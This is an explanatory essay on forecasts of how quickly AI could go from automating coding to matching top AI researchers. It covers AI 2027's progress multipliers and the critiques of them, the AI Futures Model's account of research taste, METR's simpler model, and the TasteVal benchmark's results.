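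The interviews also give a reason to doubt the SC's multiplier. The interviewers asked the five researchers about separate sources of speed-up, such as better debugging and smaller experiments. Multiplied together, those answers averaged 14, almost three times the researchers' direct guess of 5. Multiplying separate gains seems to produce answers that are too high, and Kokotajlo and Lifland used only this method for the SC. If their 5.8 is too high by the same factor, the true figure is about 2. The error could be smaller for a shorter list with more modest entries, but a multiplier of 2 or 3 is at least as defensible as 5.

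### Working the sum

The forecast combines these numbers in a computer simulation. The following reconstruction is simpler than the original code but gives nearly the same results.

Suppose the multiplier rises exponentially as the work gets done. It is 5 at the start, about 11 when half the work is complete, and 25 at the end. If the human-only time is T years, adding up the time for each small piece of work gives:

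calendar time = T × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln(25/5) = T × 0.0994

Four human-only years therefore take 4 × 0.0994 = 0.40 years, which is nearly five months.

That covers only the cases in which the SC is not already a SAR. Including the 15% chance of no wait lowers the overall median to about 3.4 human-only years, or 0.34 calendar years, which is close to the 0.3 years Kokotajlo and Lifland report. In the reconstruction, the gap has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 0.96 years, close to their figure of 0.95.

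This close match at the slow end also shows how little uncertainty the range accounts for. The reconstruction varies only the human-only time and holds the multipliers at 5 and 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they ran out of time to model uncertainty about the multipliers. They also left out growth in compute, which would shorten the gap. Their one-in-ten chance of a wait longer than about a year therefore assumes both multipliers are right.

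The next table shows how far the answer moves when the inputs change. It leaves out the 15% chance of no wait.

| Human-only time | Multiplier rises from 5 to 25 | Multiplier rises from 2 to 25 | Multiplier stays at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.20 years | 0.36 years | 1 year |
| 4 years | 0.40 years | 0.73 years | 2 years |
| 10 years | 0.99 years | 1.8 years | 5 years |

With a human-only time of 10 years, which is within the forecasters' 80% interval, the gap is about a year. If the multiplier never rises above 2, even the central estimate of 4 human-only years becomes 2 calendar years. This is pessimistic, since an AI that had nearly become a SAR would presumably help more than a pure coder. But if the multiplier starts at 2 and still reaches 25, the gap almost doubles.

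The SAR's multiplier matters much less, because more than two thirds of the calendar time goes on the first half of the work, when progress is slowest. If the multiplier were 417, the figure Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected, four human-only years of work would take 0.18 years instead of 0.40. The surveys mostly informed the SAR's multiplier, so they support the less important part of the calculation. The result depends mostly on the human-only time and the SC's multiplier, which are both guesses.

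### How much taste does the first superhuman coder have?

The human-only time also depends on the SC's initial research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland put that taste at the 25th percentile of the company's researchers, while Lifland and Jurkovic put it at the 50th or above.

An SC that starts with median research taste needs less improvement to become a SAR, so 4 human-only years may be too many for it. The forecast gives only a rough idea of how much less. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people would need about 5 years to get from an AI equal to the company's median researcher to a SAR. This is longer than the 4 years they estimate from an SC, even though they give the SC below-median taste. They explain that the SC's brilliant coding partly makes up for its taste, making it somewhat more useful overall than a median researcher.

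If an SC with median taste needed 3 human-only years, for example, the gap would be 0.3 years instead of 0.4. That is a small change compared with those in the table. The disagreement matters more as a sign that the forecasters had defined research taste only loosely. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that each chose some of the inputs and that the result is closer to Kokotajlo's view than Lifland's.

### A longer estimate from outside forecasters

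AI 2027 also included estimates of the gap from four forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, who again assumed that SC arrived in March 2027. Their combined median was 0.55 years, or between six and seven months, with a range from 0 to 2.1 years. The median would put SAR in October 2027.

FutureSearch's median gap is almost twice as long as the main forecast's, but a modest change to either uncertain input would explain the difference. In the reconstruction, raising the median human-only time from 3.4 to 5.5 years, or starting the multiplier at about 2.4 instead of 5, produces a gap of 0.55 years. The bigger difference is in the tail, where a two-year gap would give governments and companies much more time to react. FutureSearch also expects the scenario as a whole to unfold more slowly than it does in the story.

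The company was more sceptical about the date of SC itself. Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives the company's median as 2033. This is a separate disagreement, since a forecaster could think that SC is many years away and still expect SAR to follow within months.

### Is AI 2027 a bet against Amdahl's law?

The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* disputes the multipliers. Besides running experiments, people developing an AI model collect and clean data, build evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. By Amdahl's law, if tasks that take up 4% of the time get no faster, the whole process can become at most 25 times faster. If those tasks take up 20% of the time, the maximum is 5 times. The essay argues that some of these tasks will be hard to automate and that companies will not find a way around all of them.

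Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of the objection. They argued that an AI with better taste could choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. An AI that was excellent at choosing experiments could more than double the rate of progress even if it couldn't help with coding, which takes half of researchers' time.

The essay replies that choosing better experiments is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire late. This is a good point about the gap between SC and SAR, because an SC need not have much taste. But the SC's multiplier of 5 depends on using chips more efficiently when coding is nearly instant, not on better taste, and the essay offers less argument against that efficiency gain.

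The definition of SAR mattered more. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who was not an AI 2027 author, arguing that each milestone should refer to the AI's weakest relevant skill. Under that definition, a SAR must match the best human researchers at everything that would otherwise hold research up. An AI that still cannot clean data or build evaluations well enough is not yet a SAR, so the predicted multiplier of 25 does not apply to it.

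The essay's author accepted this and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But a broader definition also makes SAR harder to reach. In the comments on the original essay, the author wrote that 1.5 to 10 human-only years would be unreasonably short if a SAR had to cover all the activities involved in building better models. The objection therefore still applies to the human-only time. If the true figure is 10 years, the gap is about a year even with the original multipliers.

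Lifland expects AI's skills to be less uneven than the essay assumes, because long coding projects are also vague and hard to check. If he is right, the messy parts of AI development will delay SC more than they lengthen the gap after it. He also thinks of taste as one fairly general skill rather than several skills that each need automating.

One of AI 2027's authors replied in the same comments that "our analysis stands firm", while stressing how uncertain it was. Another commenter thought the multipliers were too high but the human-only times somewhat too long. These errors partly cancel, and the commenter expected a somewhat slower takeoff overall, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

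The remaining objection to the multipliers is mainly about compute. In pure mathematics, which needs almost no experiments, a thousand times more thinking might bring something like a thousand times more progress. But AI researchers have to wait for chips, however fast they think, so the question is how much more a better researcher can learn from the same chips. One commenter on the follow-up imagined an AI company with the same compute as OpenAI but only 300 researchers of ordinary ability, who think and write code 100 times more slowly than OpenAI's. That company would surely make much slower progress, the commenter argued, so much faster and better researchers should make much faster progress. The essay's author found this helpful but still suspected that other activities, unknown to people outside AI companies, would slow progress.

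### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of AI 2027's separate forecast of when the superhuman coder (SC) would arrive. The AI Futures Project published its full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, late that year. Most of the argument is about the curve the forecasters used to extend METR's time horizons, which does not affect the gap. But titotal also found a mistake in how the model handled progress multipliers, and the gap calculation depends on those multipliers.

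The mistake appeared when titotal ran the model backwards and got a multiplier below 1 for a few years earlier, which would mean AI had been slowing research down. The forecasters had meant to make the benefit of AI (the multiplier minus 1) grow exponentially, but their code made the whole multiplier grow exponentially. Halfway between multipliers of 1.1 and 8.5, the code gave 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. The forecasters conceded the error in their reply. It had made the median date of SC about nine months earlier.

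The same correction barely affects the gap. In the reconstruction above, four human-only years would take 0.407 calendar years instead of 0.398, a difference of about three days. The mistake matters when the multiplier starts near 1, because nearly all of it is then the speed of people working without AI, whereas most of a multiplier of 5 or more is already the benefit of AI.

Lifland later told AXRP that the forecast of SC's date had another error. The model assumed that doubling the speed of research would double the rate of progress, and did not account for ideas getting harder to find as research advances. He does not think the gap calculation has this problem. The human-only time already covers the specific research between SC and SAR, and the multiplier compares people with and without AI on that same research. Dividing the time by the multiplier is therefore valid if the human-only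 time allows enough for the research getting harder, an allowance the forecasters left to intuition.

titotal's broader complaint was about using such models at all. People should not base life decisions on a model, titotal argued, unless it has "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation". The reply is that people cannot avoid decisions that depend on when powerful AI will arrive, such as whether to spend years at law school. If they ignore the question, they are in effect assuming that it is far away. The forecasters think that intuition combined with a model is a better guide than intuition alone, and that publishing the model lets other people find its mistakes.

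People found mistakes, and the fixes changed the forecast substantially. In the simpler of the two models of SC's arrival, with Lifland's inputs, the fixes together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters describe revisions of this size as normal in a young field, and their size is also a fair guide to how much to trust the first version of such a model.

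The complaint about evidence applies more strongly to the four-month gap than to the forecast that titotal examined. The forecast of SC's date started from METR's measurements of what AI could do, but no measurements of research taste went into the gap. Critics also could not extend the estimate of human-only time backwards to check it against the past. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced that estimate with a model of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

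## How does the AI Futures Model estimate the growth of research taste?

The December 2025 model replaces the human-only time with estimates of how good AI's research taste is when the automated coder (AC) arrives and how quickly that taste improves as effective compute grows. It then uses a simulation to calculate when AI matches the best human researcher.

### Three stages and one loop

The AI Futures Project divides the simulation into three stages. Stage 1 ends with AC, whose arrival the forecasters estimate by extrapolating a trend such as METR's time horizons. Stage 2 runs from AC to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In stage 3, AI improves itself without human researchers until it becomes superintelligent or stalls for lack of compute.

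The same loop runs through every stage. Thomas Kwa of METR set out its equations in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the LessWrong version of the December post:

1. Coding labour, from people and AI, combines with experiment compute to produce experiments.
2. The rate of experiments times research taste gives research effort.
3. Research effort makes AI software more efficient, but each improvement takes more effort than the last because ideas get harder to find.
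4. Software efficiency times training compute gives effective compute.
5. More effective compute makes AI better at coding and at taste, which feeds back into steps 1 and 2.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added a delay to the loop. A simulated company now has to train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms, which makes very fast progress after AC less likely.

### Why faster coding stops helping

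Coding labour and compute can only partly replace each other. In Kwa's summary, the rate of experiments is

X = (αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where C is experiment compute, L is coding labour and α sets their relative importance. Both C and L already allow for diminishing returns. For example, L grows roughly as the square root of the number of coders, so 100 times as many coders count as 10 times the labour.

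The forecasters' central value for ρ is −0.155. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and X approaches a ceiling that depends only on compute. The forecasters are very unsure how high the ceiling is. Their 90% interval for the research speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times.

The next table assumes a ceiling of 20 times, about the middle of that interval on a logarithmic scale, and holds compute fixed.

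| Number of coders, human or AI | Rate of experiments |
|---|---|
| As today | 1 |
| 100 times as many | 2.1 times |
| 10,000 times as many | 3.9 times |
| 1 million times as many | 6.1 times |
| Unlimited | 20 times |

The formula puts no such ceiling on the gains from better taste. Research effort is the rate of experiments times taste, so doubling taste doubles research effort regardless of how much coding labour the company has. A company that already has 10,000 times today's coding labour would need another hundredfold increase to speed up its research by 57%. It could get the same gain by making each experiment 57% more valuable, slightly more than the gap the forecasters estimate between a median researcher and one at the 84th percentile.

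### Taste on a human scale

The model measures taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment. The median researcher at an AI company has a taste of 1. The forecasters assume that taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation (SD) above the median multiplies taste by the same factor. In December they estimated that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs above the median, has a taste of 3.7, which makes that factor about 1.53.

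The model calculates a company's overall research taste by substituting the AI for every researcher with worse taste, then taking the average. The last column below uses this method.

| AI's rank among the company's researchers | SDs above the median | Taste | Company's average taste, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 1 | 1.1 times |
| 84th percentile | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 times |
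| 98th percentile | 2 | 2.3 | 2.1 times |
| 99.9th percentile (SAR) | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.4 times |

An AI with median taste barely helps, because it improves on only the weaker half of the staff. Most of the gain comes late in the interval, as AI overtakes the good researchers and then the very good ones.

Lifland raised his ratio of top to median taste from 3.7 to 4 in August 2026, after seeing early results from the evaluation that Sherburn later published as TasteVal. Kokotajlo was already using about 4, and their colleague Brendan Halstead chose 4.35.

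### The taste slope

The taste slope is the number of standard deviations that AI's taste rises for a given increase in effective compute. Taste rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so if a tenfold increase raises an AI from the median to the 84th percentile, another tenfold increase raises it to the 98th.

The AI Futures Project had no trend in research taste to extrapolate, so it looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. For example, if AI went from the level of a median professional to that of the best in a thousand on some test while effective compute grew 1,000-fold, it gained 3.1 standard deviations over three tenfold increases in compute, or about 1 per tenfold increase. The forecasters assume that AI will move through the human range of taste at a similar pace.

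The estimate is indirect, and the choice of measures may bias it upwards. The skills with the best records are mostly easy to test. Taste is hard to score, so it may improve more slowly than the skills the forecasters used to estimate it.

In early 2026 Lifland's median slope was 2.1 and Kokotajlo's was 3.0, probably in SDs per year of progress at a fixed reference pace. The project's December calculations imply that each doubling of effective compute raises taste by 0.248 doublings. One SD equals about 0.61 doublings of taste, so AI gains about 0.41 SDs per doubling of effective compute, or 1.35 SDs per tenfold increase. The slopes therefore cannot be in SDs per doubling of effective compute, although Kwa's summary describes them that way. If Lifland was already using 2.1 in December, which seems likely, his slope is the gain per 36-fold increase in effective compute, which is somewhat more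 than a year's growth at recent rates.

At 1.35 SDs per tenfold increase, an AI with median taste needs about 200 times as much effective compute to match the best researcher. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* separately guesses that a tenfold increase gains about 1.2 SDs within a profession, while also allowing three times as many copies of the AI running 1.25 times as fast. The two rates are close, but the guess comes with "huge error bars", so it is only modest support for the 1.35 figure.

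### How long the interval lasts

The AI Futures Project lists three things that determine the speed of stage 2: how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when AC arrives, and how quickly taste improves after that.

The December post forecasts the time from AC to superintelligence, but not the shorter time from AC to SAR. With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26% chance that getting from AC to superintelligence takes less than a year and a 43% chance that it takes less than three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production. Since SAR comes before superintelligence in the model, the chances of getting from AC to SAR in less than one or three years must be at least as high.

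Suppose that before AC, software becomes 5 times as efficient and compute grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, as Kwa assumes for early 2026. Suppose also that AC then speeds up software progress by a constant factor, and that AI gains 1.35 SDs of taste per tenfold increase in effective compute. The table gives a rough estimate of how long AI would take to get from AC to SAR.

| Taste of the first AC | Software progress no faster | 3 times faster | 5 times faster |
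|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 2.5 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |
| Median | 2.1 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| 84th percentile | 1.4 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |

In the full model, the speed would change over time, but two of the changes nearly cancel out. In the middle case, the company's average taste triples by the time SAR arrives, while ideas become about four times harder to find.

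Kokotajlo's version of the December model starts near the median. He found that its AI reached the taste of a median AI company researcher in May 2030, a few months after his date for AC. He thought this sounded about right. The first AC would then have somewhat below-median taste, and the interval would cover most of the human range.

In a reply to readers of the AI Futures Project's April 2026 post, Lifland called the slope "by far the most important parameter for takeoff". Replacing Kokotajlo's slope of 3.0 with Lifland's 2.1, and changing nothing else, lengthens the time from AC to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. At a constant pace, a 30% lower slope would lengthen the time by only 43%. The rest of the increase comes from feedback, because AI whose taste improves more slowly also contributes less to the next improvement.

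The interval from AC to superintelligence also depends on when AC arrives. One reader noticed that making time horizons grow more slowly lengthened the interval from 2.7 years to more than 4, although time horizons are supposed to affect only stage 1. Lifland suspected that this happened because compute is growing more slowly when a later AC arrives. He tested this by delaying AC in two ways. Both put AC at around the start of 2040 and gave an interval of four years and two months. A company that automates coding soon, while it is still adding chips quickly, should therefore expect a shorter interval than one that does so in the late 2030s.

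Kokotajlo is unsure about that pattern. He suggests that if AC comes late, companies will have accumulated so much compute that progress could then be extremely fast.

### When taste can feed its own growth

Once AI does all the research, better research taste produces better algorithms, which produce AI with better taste. If this loop keeps getting faster with no extra compute and no improvement in coding, the AI Futures Project calls it a taste-only singularity.

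Whether that happens depends on m, the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of software efficiency, S, is proportional to taste divided by S^β. With compute fixed, taste is proportional to S^m, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(m − β). It rises as software improves if m is greater than β, and falls if m is smaller.

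For taste to double, S must grow by a factor of 2^(1/m). The growth rate meanwhile changes by a factor of 2^(1 − β/m), so each doubling of taste takes

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. In the December model's median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248:

b = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) = 2^0.27 ≈ 1.2

Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If the first took six months, the next three would take about 7, 9 and 10 months, so there is no taste-only singularity. Under AI 2027's assumptions b was about 0.7, and after a first doubling of six months the next three would take about 4, 3 and 2 months. If nothing intervened, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months. (Both models include limits on how far software can improve.)

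The forecasters were much less certain than the median case suggests. In 38% of the December simulations the doublings sped up, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as in AI 2027. Among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had a speedup at least that large. This share is higher partly because the forecasters assumed that if AI coding improves quickly, AI taste probably will too.

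The median was also close to the dividing line, and a slope 27% higher would have crossed it. The next table applies later estimates of the slope and the top-to-median ratio to the formula, keeping β and everything else at the December values.

| Estimates | Slope | Top-to-median ratio | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.21 |
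| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3.0 | 4 | 0.89 |

These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about the slope, but they put the forecasters on opposite sides of the threshold for a taste-only singularity. Whether the median case contains such a singularity is therefore not very informative. In practice, growing compute and better coding also speed up progress, so AI could still improve very quickly with b slightly above 1.

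The formula describes what happens after SAR. In the interval before SAR, people still contribute some of the taste, so improvements in the AI's taste raise the company's average less than proportionally. But the slope affects both periods, so a forecaster who expects explosive progress after SAR will usually expect a short interval before it.

### Taste beyond the human range

An earlier forum post, *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, argues that taste could rise far above the best human's, because nothing in the variation among humans suggests that the best researchers are near a limit. The best researchers have nearly the same brain size, genes and experience as colleagues at the 90th percentile, yet they seem to learn perhaps ten times as much from each experiment. If such small differences matter so much, a population trillions of times larger should include people whose taste is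 at least ten times better still. AI designs can also vary far more than human brains do.

The result depends heavily on how much human researchers differ, and the December model uses a much smaller figure. In that model, the best researcher gets only 2.2 times as much from an experiment as one at the 90th percentile. If the ratio were ten, with everything else unchanged, each SD would be worth a factor of 3.5 and b would fall to about 0.67, well within the range for a taste-only singularity. Neither figure is based on measurements of what researchers achieve with the same compute.

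Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research accepted that taste might increase the returns to better algorithms. He guessed that a tenfold improvement in algorithms might then multiply AI's research labour by 10^1.3, or about 20, instead of 10. He said he had no strong view on the size of the effect.

Kwa questioned whether the exponential scale holds far above the human range. An AI 9 SDs above the median would have a taste of about 3.7^3, or 50, and Kwa had "no idea" whether it could find research ideas 50 times better. One of the modellers replied that the full model includes limits on taste, which make it grow more slowly than exponentially at high levels. A survey of 12 people supported the exponential assumption within the human range. Their answers implied almost the same gain per SD between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top, with a ratio of 1.01 if the company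 has 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if it has 100.

Twelve people's impressions are weak evidence, and they cannot show what happens at 9 SDs. But this objection matters mainly for superintelligence. The interval ends at the level of the best human researcher, so its length depends on the human part of the scale.

### Whether a few people set the direction

Kwa's other objection, which applies directly to the interval, is that the model averages taste over everyone, so the top three researchers in a company of 1,000 hardly affect the average. In a real company, those three might choose the research directions for everyone else. A modeller replied that the team had planned to replace the simple average but ran out of time, and added that the model does not really represent how people and AI might combine their taste, for instance by having a person choose between an AI's proposals.

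If a few leaders do set the direction, the company already benefits from much of their taste. Suppose its effective taste today is 3, instead of the simple average of 1.1. An AI with the taste of a very good researcher, at 2.3, would add little, and even a SAR at 3.7 would improve research by only 23%, instead of making it 3.4 times as effective. AI taste would contribute almost nothing until near the end of the interval, so progress towards SAR would be slower than the model predicts. Until then, the leaders would also be very hard to replace, even if AI had overtaken most of their colleagues.

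Letting people and AI combine their taste would have the opposite effect. An AI that proposes a thousand experiments might be useful to a leader with excellent judgement even if the one it ranks highest is usually a poor choice. That would speed up research during the interval, but it could also give companies a reason to keep human researchers after AI alone had matched them.

### Taste as accumulated experience

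Another commenter on the LessWrong version objected to treating taste as a general ability that comes with effective compute. In the commenter's view, taste consists of rules of thumb about which experiments will be informative, and researchers acquire it by running experiments or learning from people who have. Taste also goes out of date, so a researcher whose intuitions come from small models may have to return to trial and error when models become much larger or train on different data.

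An AI could get a one-time head start by reading every textbook and interviewing every expert. After that, its taste would depend on how many experiments the company could run and how much the AI learned from each. Automated coding would let the company run more experiments only until compute became the limit. Faster research progress would also make old intuitions lose their value sooner.

This is a reason to think the slope is too high. Most tests of AI have fixed questions or rules, so AI's past speed through the human range shows how quickly it catches up with a target that stays still, but a researcher's target moves. If that target moved several times faster after AC, AI might need much more effective compute to gain each SD than the historical comparison suggests.

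However, human researchers would face the same problem, and SAR is defined relative to them. The objection is strongest if AI still needs many more examples than a person does, because each change of direction would then give human researchers a temporary advantage, even late in the interval.

### METR's model without taste

Kwa considered the AI Futures Model too complicated, and the alternative that he published through METR in February 2026 has 8 parameters instead of 33. About six of those he dropped concern research taste. In his model the rate of software progress is

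(L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where L is human labour, C is compute, S is software efficiency and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute. People work only on tasks that AI cannot do, so when AI has automated 90% of them, each remaining task gets ten times as much human attention.

The automated share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa assumes that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. The same curve implies that going from 90% to 99% takes between about 36 and 24,000 times as much, and around 900 times in the middle of the range. The December 2025 model implies that taking AI's taste from the median to the top of the human range requires 200 times as much. Kwa's model therefore also has a long final stretch in which people do a shrinking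 share of the work, but it does not specify what that work is.

The simpler model works well for forecasting when AI will do nearly all AI research. Kwa found that the larger model's conclusions were fairly robust to his simplifications, and he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. Although he made several cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates quite everything, research output was 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035 in most of his simulations.

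The AI Futures Model's extra detail has not made it reliably accurate either. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported that AI was already speeding up progress by an amount they had given less than a 4% chance in August, even in their most aggressive forecast.

Kwa says his model predicts when automation arrives but not how fast progress will be after SAR, because superhuman taste could make research far more efficient. He does not claim that the model can replace the account of taste. He suspects that coding and taste may be two ends of one spectrum, from small tasks to large ones. If so, an AI's coding ability should closely predict its taste, and the two should rise together. Researchers can test this by measuring the two separately.

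## How well do AI systems choose and interpret experiments?

TasteVal is the most direct attempt to measure research taste separately from coding. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research published it in October 2026, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project helped design it. On its main measure, the best AI system designs experiments better than human experts. Other recent tests suggest that AI is much weaker at choosing which problem to work on.

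### Taking coding out of the test

Each attempt at a TasteVal task involves two AI agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes an experiment in words and later reads a report of the results. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program and runs it. It has to send back any description that leaves out something important, because filling the gap would itself take some taste. Two other models check the messages to stop the Researcher from dictating code and the Coder from suggesting what to try next.

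Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that solutions don't end up in training data, but they published an unused one. The Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and has to pick 500 million of them for training a small language model. It can adjust some settings but not the training program, so the result depends mostly on which text it picks. The score is how well the finished model predicts new text, averaged over the nine languages. The choice is difficult because the pool contains 1.2 billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu. In the published example, the first experiment gives every language an equal share, without any filtering, as a baseline for later choices.

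An attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip widely used in AI research, within an overall limit of 120 hours. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time. Only the time the chip is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so the Researcher can think between experiments without using up that allowance.

The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They had the same Coder and budgets, and at least two experts attempted each task. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

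### Twice the taste for half the compute

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how many hours of computing the best human attempt and a model need to reach the same score. If the human attempt ends with a score of 1 after 40 hours and the model reaches that score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model never reaches the human attempt's final score, the multiplier is based on how long the human attempt took to reach the model's score. For example, if the human attempt took 10 hours to reach the score the model had after 40, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

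A second measure, the performance multiplier, compares final scores regardless of how long the model took. The scores are scaled so that a deliberately poor submission gets 0 and the expert gets 1. If the model that reached 1 after 20 hours finished at 1.5, its performance multiplier would be 1.5.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models from 2023 to 2026, with six attempts per task. Some of the results follow, from weakest to strongest.

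| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
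| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the human baseline. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude between them, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure. The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0) since then.

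A Researcher that never sees the code might miss clues that a person doing the whole job would notice. To test whether this holds models back, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when the jobs were split, so splitting them seems to make little difference.

### Why final scores show no acceleration

The performance multiplier has doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear change in December 2025. Both trends can hold because scores usually rise more slowly as an attempt goes on.

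If an expert scores 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40, a model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 after 20 hours. Its compute multiplier is therefore 2, although its final score is only 10% better than the expert's. A model that is always 0.2 ahead reaches 1.0 after 10 hours, so its multiplier is 4. In this example, each additional 0.1 of lead doubles the compute multiplier.

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about ninefold and the performance multiplier rose threefold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose eightfold, but the performance multiplier rose only 1.6-fold. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from models reaching the flat part of the curve, where a slightly better result saves many hours.

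The acceleration is still real. Compute for experiments is scarce, and a company that gets the same results from its chips in half the time is doing research twice as fast. But the compute multiplier measures how quickly a model matches the experts' final results, not how far it can surpass them. Judging by the final scores, Opus 5.5 went about 14% further than the experts. If the most valuable discoveries are well beyond what an expert could reach with the same budget, the slower trend is the better guide.

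### How the models work

The experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, twice as many as Opus 5.5, and typically changed one thing at a time. Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea halfway through.

Models were also worse than the experts at telling whether a result was due to chance. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest humans began by measuring how much the score varied by chance between runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. If chance alone moves the score by 0.02, a gain of 0.01 from a new way of filtering text is no reason to keep the filter, and further experiments that rely on it may be wasted. TasteVal's scoring is designed to have little noise, so this weakness probably matters less there than in ordinary research.

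A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore asked models to use earlier attempts to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The simplest method is to guess the previous score. Models have closed about half the gap between that method's error and the error that randomness makes unavoidable. Their predictions have improved steadily since GPT-4 Turbo, and if the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by around October 2030. Models can evidently get much better at choosing experiments without becoming excellent at predicting the results.

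More thinking may also have helped. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current one finished first. It searched the literature more widely and often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. It used compute about 1.4 times as efficiently and cost 53% more, but the interval for the efficiency gain was 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be chance. If the effect is real, a company short of chips for experiments could partly compensate by paying for more thinking about each experiment.

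Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 compare 540 of the AI models' final submissions with the published literature. None contained a major component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. Most of the weaker submissions followed a known recipe, while most of the stronger ones combined several known methods. Some submissions, mainly from recent models, changed a method substantially.

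But the human experts did not invent new methods either. Of their submissions, 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified a known method. So invention does not explain the gap between people and AI on these tasks. A good combination of existing methods was enough to do well, so success on these tasks is weak evidence about whether AI could invent something like the transformer.

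### What the trend would do to the forecasts

The AI Futures Model has had to estimate the growth of research taste indirectly, but TasteVal now provides a measurement. Because the model ties taste to general capability, Jaffe and Sherburn compared their results with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, while Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 imply a doubling about every 8 points.

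| Result of the AI Futures Model | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn describe this as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the recent trend will continue and that it also holds for research that uses far more than one chip. It also assumes that the parts of taste they did not test, such as choosing problems, will improve as fast as the parts they tested.

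The forecast depends heavily on the assumption about the untested parts. Suppose that designing experiments and choosing problems contribute equally to research taste, and that the choice of problems improves only as fast as TasteVal's multiplier did before December 2025, doubling every 15.7 points. Averaging the two growth rates gives a doubling of overall taste about every 7 points. That is close to what Kokotajlo already assumed, so most of the change in the forecast would disappear.

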